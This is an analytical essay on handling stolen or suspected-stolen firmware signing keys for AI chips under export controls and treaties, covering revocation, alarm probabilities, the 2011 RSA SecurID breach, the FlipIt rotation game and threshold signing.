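*The Broken Shield*, the 2018 follow-up to "Certified Malware", examined how well revocation works for signed Windows software. The paper covers three tasks: finding the abused certificate, revoking it correctly and informing the computers that rely on it. The researchers found late revocations, wrong revocation dates and computers that still trusted revoked certificates. A public leak makes the first task easier, but the other two still have to be done.

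Caliptra's revocation fuses block everything the key ever signed, which avoids the problem of choosing a date. The vendor must then use a new key to re-sign every release that is still in use.

Uncertainty about when the key was stolen also makes it hard to decide which old attestation reports to trust. Suppose a manufacturer created its attestation root in January 2025, intruders entered its network in March 2026 and someone posted the key that June. Verifiers who distrust only reports made after the posting may accept forgeries made between March and June. If they distrust everything since January 2025, they reject more than a year of probably genuine reports. Distrusting reports from March 2026 onward is reasonable only if investigators are confident that they have found the first break-in.

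A revocation can fail to reach some computers even after the vendor has published it. In July 2024, Microsoft released an update that blocked programs that could bypass Secure Boot. Matrosov and Pagani found that the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, hadn't included the change in its shared list. For about six months, machines that relied on that list had no protection from a publicly known bypass.

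Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 Secure Boot certificates is a useful comparison because no key was lost. Windows PCs use these certificates to check which start-up programs to trust. Microsoft created the replacements in 2023 and began distributing them in 2024, before the old certificates expired between June and October 2026. It also needed help from PC makers, who must use their platform keys to approve part of the change.

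PCs that missed the change should still start, because their firmware generally doesn't enforce the expiry dates, but they lose access to some later security fixes for the start-up process. Microsoft would therefore learn little about the rotation's success by counting working PCs, and would need to count those with the new certificates. Adding the new certificates doesn't by itself block the old ones. A custodian whose key is public has to do both, with far less than three years to prepare.

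### Chips whose owners don't want protection

Revocation protects owners who want to keep malicious firmware off their chips. It can't restore limits on a chip whose owner wants to remove them, because that owner can keep the chip offline and never install the update or blow the fuse. For the fleet of one million chips discussed earlier, we assume that cooperative owners continue to move 5% of their remaining chips each day.

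| Group | Chips after 60 days | Effect of the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative owners who have moved | About 859,000 | Their chips reject firmware signed with the lost key |
| Cooperative owners who haven't moved yet | About 41,000 | None so far |
| Owners who want the limits gone | 100,000 | None |

The custodian could truthfully announce that 86% of the fleet had moved. That would be a good result for cybersecurity but could be close to worthless for export control, because the 100,000 chips that the controls were meant to stop might all be running without them. Faster updates would shrink the group of 41,000 but leave the 100,000 unchanged.

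Withholding support or permission to buy more chips may persuade a cloud company that has exceeded its limits to comply, but not a smuggler who never expected to get either. The controls would recover mainly as new chips that trust a different key are sold and the old ones wear out or become too slow to matter.

Until then, verifiers should keep the unmoved chips on a separate list and ignore their attestations. Being on the list shouldn't count as proof of cheating, because some chips have no spare key and some owners are waiting for a training run to finish. A deadline would help with the owners who are waiting. After it passes, a treaty inspector could ask to see the remaining chips in person, and a cloud customer with sensitive data could choose other machines.

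## What should be done when a silent theft is suspected?

Anyone can test whether a key posted online is genuine, but a custodian has no such test for a suspected silent theft. Its evidence may be a firmware image missing from its signing ledger, an odd attestation report or traces of an intruder, and each can have an innocent cause. Even if the theft is real, the custodian may not know when or how it happened. It then can't say which old signatures are safe, or be sure that the thief won't copy the replacement key the same way.

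The probabilities and costs below are invented examples unless the text names a source.

### How much should one alarm count?

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has copied the root key. The custodian's monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of cases where the key has been copied, and in 5% of cases where it hasn't. Out of 10,000 custodians in this position, 200 have lost their key, and 180 of those get an alarm. Of the other 9,800, 490 get a false alarm. The probability of theft after an alarm is therefore

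180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

The alarm is probably false, but it may still justify replacing the key. Rotation is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of theft, *L* is the loss that rotation would prevent and *C* is its cost. *L* leaves out the harm from smuggled chips already in use, because their owners won't install the new key. If *L* is $500 million, the expected saving is just under $135 million.

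| Situation | Cost of acting | Probability of theft at which it pays | Worthwhile after one alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips have a spare key | $30 million | 6% | Yes |
| No spare key, but replacing the 10,000 most sensitive chips would prevent nearly all the loss | $300 million | 60% | No |
| No spare key, and all 900,000 chips of cooperative owners need replacing | $27 billion | Never | No |

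A spare key also makes the accuracy of the custodian's 2% estimate less important. If the true probability of theft before the alarm were 0.5%, the probability after it would be about 8%, which is still enough to justify a $30 million rotation. Using the last spare calls for more caution, because a false alarm could use it up and leave none for a real theft. If keeping it in reserve is worth $100 million, using it effectively costs $130 million, and rotating and not rotating are almost equally good choices.

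Without a spare key, the custodian needs better evidence. If alarms are independent, each one multiplies the odds of theft by 0.9/0.05, or 18. A second alarm of the same quality would then raise the probability from 27% to 87%, enough to justify replacing the most sensitive chips. But a single gap in the signing ledger could make two genuine images look forged, in which case the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

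Some evidence is much stronger than this. Suppose a comparison with a complete ledger gives a false alarm only 0.1% of the time but catches just 30% of thefts, because few forged images reach the custodian. An alarm from that test would raise the chance of theft from 2% to 86%, while no alarm would lower it only to 1.4%.

### The thief may still be inside

Microsoft never established how Storm-0558 got the company's signing key. A custodian who doesn't know how a key was stolen might create the new one on a network that the thief can still enter. A 40% chance of this would reduce the expected saving from rotation from about $134 million to $81 million. That still exceeds the $30 million cost of rotation, but the custodian may soon need another spare key.

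The key's operator should create the replacement key on new equipment at a different site, with as few of the same staff as possible. If spare keys already exist, it should choose one that was never stored with the suspect key. It also needs to preserve the old signing device and its records, which may be the only evidence of how the thief got in.

If no one knows when the key was stolen, years of attestations are in doubt. A thief can sign a report today and backdate it by two years. A verifier can rule out backdating if it stored the report at the time, along with the random challenge that the chip had to answer. The stored report could still be false, though, because the thief may already have had the key by then.

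### Revoke, watch or repair quietly

Revoking the key at once makes most sense when the thief is using it against other people's chips, because the damage falls with each chip that moves to a new key. But the thief then learns that the custodian knows about the theft. In the timing model, he now has little reason to save the key for later, so he may use it immediately on chips that haven't moved, or publish it. He may also try another way in, as Storm-0558 did when it switched to phishing after its stolen key was revoked.

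The custodian could instead leave the key in place for a while and watch how the thief uses it. This could reveal who he is, which chips he can reach and how he got the key. Such intelligence is easy to lose. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Coviello (2011) said that state intruders go quiet after they get into a network, set up backup routes, monitor the victim's response and adapt to it. He was the executive chairman of RSA, a security company that had been attacked that March.

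Even an indirect response can alert an intruder. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that after the RSA attack, the US government's computer emergency team published a list of suspicious internet domains without mentioning RSA. A company that had provided many of the domains closed the accounts behind them. One account holder soon emailed to ask why his domain was gone and to request its return. The company's founder thought the closure had probably cut off the intruders' communications or stopped them from covering their tracks.

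Whether watching is worthwhile depends mainly on the risk that the thief notices. Suppose the theft is real and the custodian watches for 30 days, while the thief does $1 million of damage a day to other owners. Suppose also that watching has a 40% chance of revealing how the thief got in, which would prevent a second theft costing $200 million. The expected gain is $80 million and the damage is $30 million, leaving a net gain of $50 million. If the thief notices and publishes the key, the extra loss is $300 million, so watching is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 17%.

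Those figures combine losses that fall on different people. The custodian and its government get the intelligence, while the owners of exposed chips suffer the damage without agreeing to it. Watching the thief is much easier to defend if he is using the key only on smuggled chips in his own data centre, where revocation would do nothing. The custodian could decide in advance to stop watching once a forged image appears on anyone else's chips.

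A quiet repair replaces the key in what looks like a routine update. It protects some owners without giving the thief a reason to hurry, and a false alarm causes no public embarrassment. The update looks routine only if the custodian changes keys regularly. If a vendor using a design like Caliptra's switches to a spare key after five years with the same one, a thief can see the change in the firmware image. Owners must also disable the old key, and an unusual instruction to do so would reveal the repair.

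Owners who think an update is routine will probably install it more slowly. If they move 1% of their remaining chips a day instead of 5%, only 26% will have moved after 30 days, compared with 79%. Quiet repair therefore suits weak evidence of theft better than an attack in progress. It is probably the best of these choices when the chance of theft is 27%, a spare key is cheap and there is no sign of harm to other owners. Forged firmware in someone else's data centre would call for revoking the key immediately.

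### RSA SecurID

RSA, the company that shares its name with the signature scheme, faced these choices in 2011. It sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code for logging in to a network. Each token contained its own secret key. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* (2011) explains that a known tool could calculate a token's codes from its secret record, though another comment points out that an attacker would still need the user's PIN.

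On 17 March RSA announced that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. In an open letter, RSA said it was confident that the information did not enable "a successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but warned that it could weaken the product as part of a broader attack. RSA repeated the reassurance in a separate note to customers, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, and urged them to act immediately. Neither the letter nor the note's summary specified what the intruders had taken.

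Computerwoche's *RSA detailing SecurID hack to customers sworn to secrecy* reports that RSA gave more detail to customers who signed non-disclosure agreements, describing a worst case and clearer remedies. Sources close to the company said it had not offered the agreement to everyone.

By late May, the press had reported that someone had attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, possibly with the stolen information. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a blog post hosted by Columbia University, argued that the incident showed the danger of keeping information from the many companies and government agencies that relied on the tokens. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack.

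The following Monday, 81 days after its first announcement, RSA offered replacement tokens much more widely. In a letter reproduced in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011), it offered them to customers with concentrated groups of users, typically companies protecting their networks and intellectual property. It offered businesses with many consumers, such as banks, help detecting risky logins instead. RSA also disclosed that it had already been helping defence companies replace their tokens early, because the attack suggested that the thief wanted defence secrets rather than money.

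That priority fits what later became public. Coviello told Congress in October that RSA knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had reportedly been a factor, and that the attack had failed. That count would not include attacks that nobody noticed. But RSA's public position had made customers trust it less. According to IEEE Spectrum's *RSA tries to quell customer anger by offering new security tokens*, which cites the New York Times, RSA had insisted until that Monday that the tokens didn't need replacing. Customers also complained that they had too little information to assess the risk themselves.

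Lockheed took two weeks to replace 45,000 RSA tokens in an emergency, and about 40 million were in use worldwide. Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011) reports that EMC, RSA's parent company, recorded $66.3 million in customer remediation costs for April to June. At the end of June, EMC had a reserve of $81.3 million and expected to finish most of the work that year. The reserve comes to about $2 for each token in use, while an AI chip can cost $30,000.

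RSA also had better information than many custodians would have. It caught the intruders during the attack, so it knew roughly when the theft happened. According to a Verizon report that Coviello cited, outsiders had notified the victim in 86% of the breaches studied.

### Whom to tell

Owners need to know enough to protect their chips, but an announcement to every owner will probably reach the thief, who may be a customer. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the secret. With ten recipients, the chance that at least one leaks it is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. A non-disclosure agreement won't stop a spy, though it may discourage honest customers from talking.

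The custodian could tell every owner what to do but give only a few the reason. RSA's experience suggests that this doesn't work well for long, because customers who get an urgent instruction without a reason can't judge how much disruption to accept. The custodian would also find it hard to explain an instruction to disable a key without admitting that it suspects a theft. If it wants owners to interrupt training runs, it will probably have to tell them that someone may have the key.

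Allied governments can compare their attestation records and firmware images with the custodian's, and their intelligence services may know who the thief is. But one of those services could be the thief, as British and American agencies allegedly were in the Gemalto case.

Information sharing can fail even among parties that trust each other. Coviello complained that US agencies tended to classify details of attacks on commercial networks too highly, and that companies worried about legal liability for what they shared. A chip vendor whose evidence came from its own government might have to wait for permission to warn a foreign customer.

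Treaty partners rely on the attestations to judge whether others are keeping the agreement, so they lose most from a delay in disclosure. They also have reason to doubt the custodian's account. If an American company says its key was stolen, a Chinese partner may suspect that the US government ordered the company to sign a suspicious image, or stole the key itself. The US government could also have learned of a real theft months earlier and used the delay to collect intelligence.

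Besides keeping a public log, the custodian could prove when it first became suspicious. On the day of the alarm, it would write a dated report, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the contents from the hash, and publish only the hash. Months later it would release the report and the number, and anyone could check that they matched the hash. To avoid alerting the thief, it could publish a hash every week whether or not anything had happened. A match would show that the custodian hadn't invented the suspicion afterwards, but it wouldn't prove that its government was innocent.

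If the custodian can't persuade its partners, the safest course is for all sides to stop relying on the key and inspect chips in person until a replacement is ready. The repair would then no longer be secret, but continued secrecy could damage the agreement more than the theft itself.

### FlipIt

A custodian that rotates the key regularly, without waiting for an alarm, limits how long an undetected thief can use it. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game, FlipIt, that helps to work out how often to rotate. Three researchers at RSA Laboratories and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest devised it after the SecurID theft. Two players compete for a resource such as a secret key. Either can seize it at any time at a fixed cost, and neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who had control only by moving.

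Each player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource, minus what it spends on moves. In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose the custodian rotates the key every four years and the thief steals it every eight. There is a 4/8 chance that a theft falls within any four-year interval. When it does, it falls halfway through on average, so the thief keeps control for half the interval. He is therefore in control for

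4/8 × 1/2 = 25%

of the time.

For certain costs, those intervals are also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own schedule. Costs are measured in years of control, so a cost of 1 equals the value of controlling the key for a year. If a rotation costs *k*₀ and a theft costs a larger amount, *k*₁, van Dijk and colleagues show that the custodian should rotate every 2*k*₁ years and the thief should steal every 2*k*₁²/*k*₀ years. If a rotation costs 1 and a theft costs 2, the intervals are four and eight years. If a rotation costs more than a theft, the custodian should rotate every 2*k*₀²/*k*₁ years and the thief should steal every 2*k*₀ years.

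| | Rotation costs 1, theft costs 2 | Rotation costs 4, theft costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian rotates every | 4 years | 16 years |
| Thief steals every | 8 years | 8 years |
| Thief's share of the time | 25% | 75% |
| Custodian's benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thief's benefit | 0 | 0.5 |

The player with the higher cost gets zero benefit in equilibrium. The thief in the first column still has the key a quarter of the time, but his thefts cost him as much as he gains from them. Low-cost rotation is therefore valuable even if the custodian never detects a theft. An unexplained theft is dangerous in the model too, because a thief who is still inside the custodian's network can copy the next key at almost no cost, and his cost may then fall below the custodian's.

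A thief who can see when the key changes can steal it again just after each rotation and control it nearly all the time, as Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues point out in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. AI chip firmware could reveal each rotation, since every release may show which key signed it. Against such a thief, Bowers and colleagues recommend rotating the key at random intervals, or so often that stealing it is no longer worthwhile.

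In one worked example, a company has 10,000 authentication keys. An attack costs $10,000, and each stolen key is worth about $4 a year to the attacker, so the whole set is worth $40,000 a year. If the company replaces every key at least every three months, the attacker can't profit even if he knows the schedule. Each replacement costs about $1, so the company spends about $4 per key a year.

### Where fused keys break the model

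The same calculation can require more rotations than an AI chip's root key allows. Suppose stealing the key costs a state $20 million and having it is worth $80 million a year. The ratio is the same as in the company's example, so the custodian would again have to rotate the key every three months. A chip with three spare keys would run out of them after nine months. The thief could then copy the last key and use it for the rest of the chip's life.

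Some designs have no spare key. In Petrie's 2025 off-switch, the public keys used to check licences are part of the circuit, to prevent anyone from setting them wrongly after manufacture. The custodian could give later batches a different key, but could never rotate the key on a chip it had already sold.

A few spare keys may be enough for slow, routine rotation. If a chip stays in use for six years and the custodian rotates keys every four, the chip needs only one spare for routine use, and the others can be kept for emergencies. Giving each new batch of chips a new key uses no spares on older chips. The supply of spares becomes a problem when a custodian facing a determined thief relies only on fast rotation to make theft unprofitable.

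FlipIt also assumes that only one player has control at a time, but a thief and a custodian can both sign with the same key. Nor does rotating the key recover smuggled chips. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant for signing keys in which the custodian learns of a theft only when it intercepts a forged signature and recognises it as false. This variant is closer to the AI chip problem, but they don't solve the variant.

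### Splitting the key

Threshold signing, which Petrie suggests for licences, makes the theft itself harder. Suppose each of three regulators has a 2% chance of losing its key to a thief, and a licence needs two signatures. If the risks are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least two keys is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

Splitting the key also lowers the probability of theft after an alarm. With a starting probability of 0.12% instead of 2%, the chance of theft after the alarm in the earlier example would be about 2% instead of 27%. The expected saving from rotation would be about $10 million, too little to justify its $30 million cost. A custodian that splits its key therefore needs to rotate less often and wastes fewer spares on false alarms.

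Splitting the key raises the thief's cost in FlipIt. Bowers and colleagues note that if a key is divided among several servers and every part is needed, the thief has to break into all of them. A theft that costs 2 with one server would cost 6 with three equally secure servers. The equilibrium interval between rotations would lengthen from 4 years to 12, and the share of time the thief controls the key would fall from 25% to about 8%.

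The regulators could each have a separate key, in which case the chip must store several public keys and check several signatures. They could instead hold shares of one key and compute a single ordinary signature together without assembling the key, so the chip needs no changes. The regulators can also renew their shares without changing the public key, which is useful for chips with few spare keys.

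In a toy example, two regulators split a private key of 20 into shares of 7 and 13. To renew the shares, they add 5 to the first and subtract 5 from the second, which gives 12 and 8 and leaves the key at 20. A thief who copied the old 7 and later steals the new 8 gets 15, which is useless. Real schemes use very large random numbers, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. The regulators could renew the shares every month without using up a fuse. If they erase the old shares each time, a thief would have to steal enough shares within the same month to recover the key.

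The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the thefts of the shares are independent. If all three regulators use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it lets the thief copy every share, the total risk is about 1.1%, roughly nine times the calculated 0.12%. The regulators would do better to use different equipment, buildings and staff. They should also create the shares separately, because if one machine makes the whole key and then divides it, a thief could copy the whole key from that machine.

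A higher signature threshold makes the system easier to stop. If all three signatures are required, losing one share prevents any further licences, and the chips halt when their current ones run out. If two of the three are enough, the scheme survives the loss of one share but not two.

After a suspected theft, the regulators need a new key, because splitting the old key into shares doesn't stop a thief from using a copy of it. Renewing the shares of a key that was already split doesn't help either once the thief has collected enough of them to reconstruct it. A split key could still reduce suspicion between governments that don't trust each other when an unexplained signature appears. If every valid signature needs a share held by the Chinese regulator, the US government can't have made one without stealing that share.

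Threshold signing protects the key, but an intruder can still deceive the signers. If the intruder alters the firmware before the signers see it, all of them may approve the malicious version unless they check it with a reproducible build.
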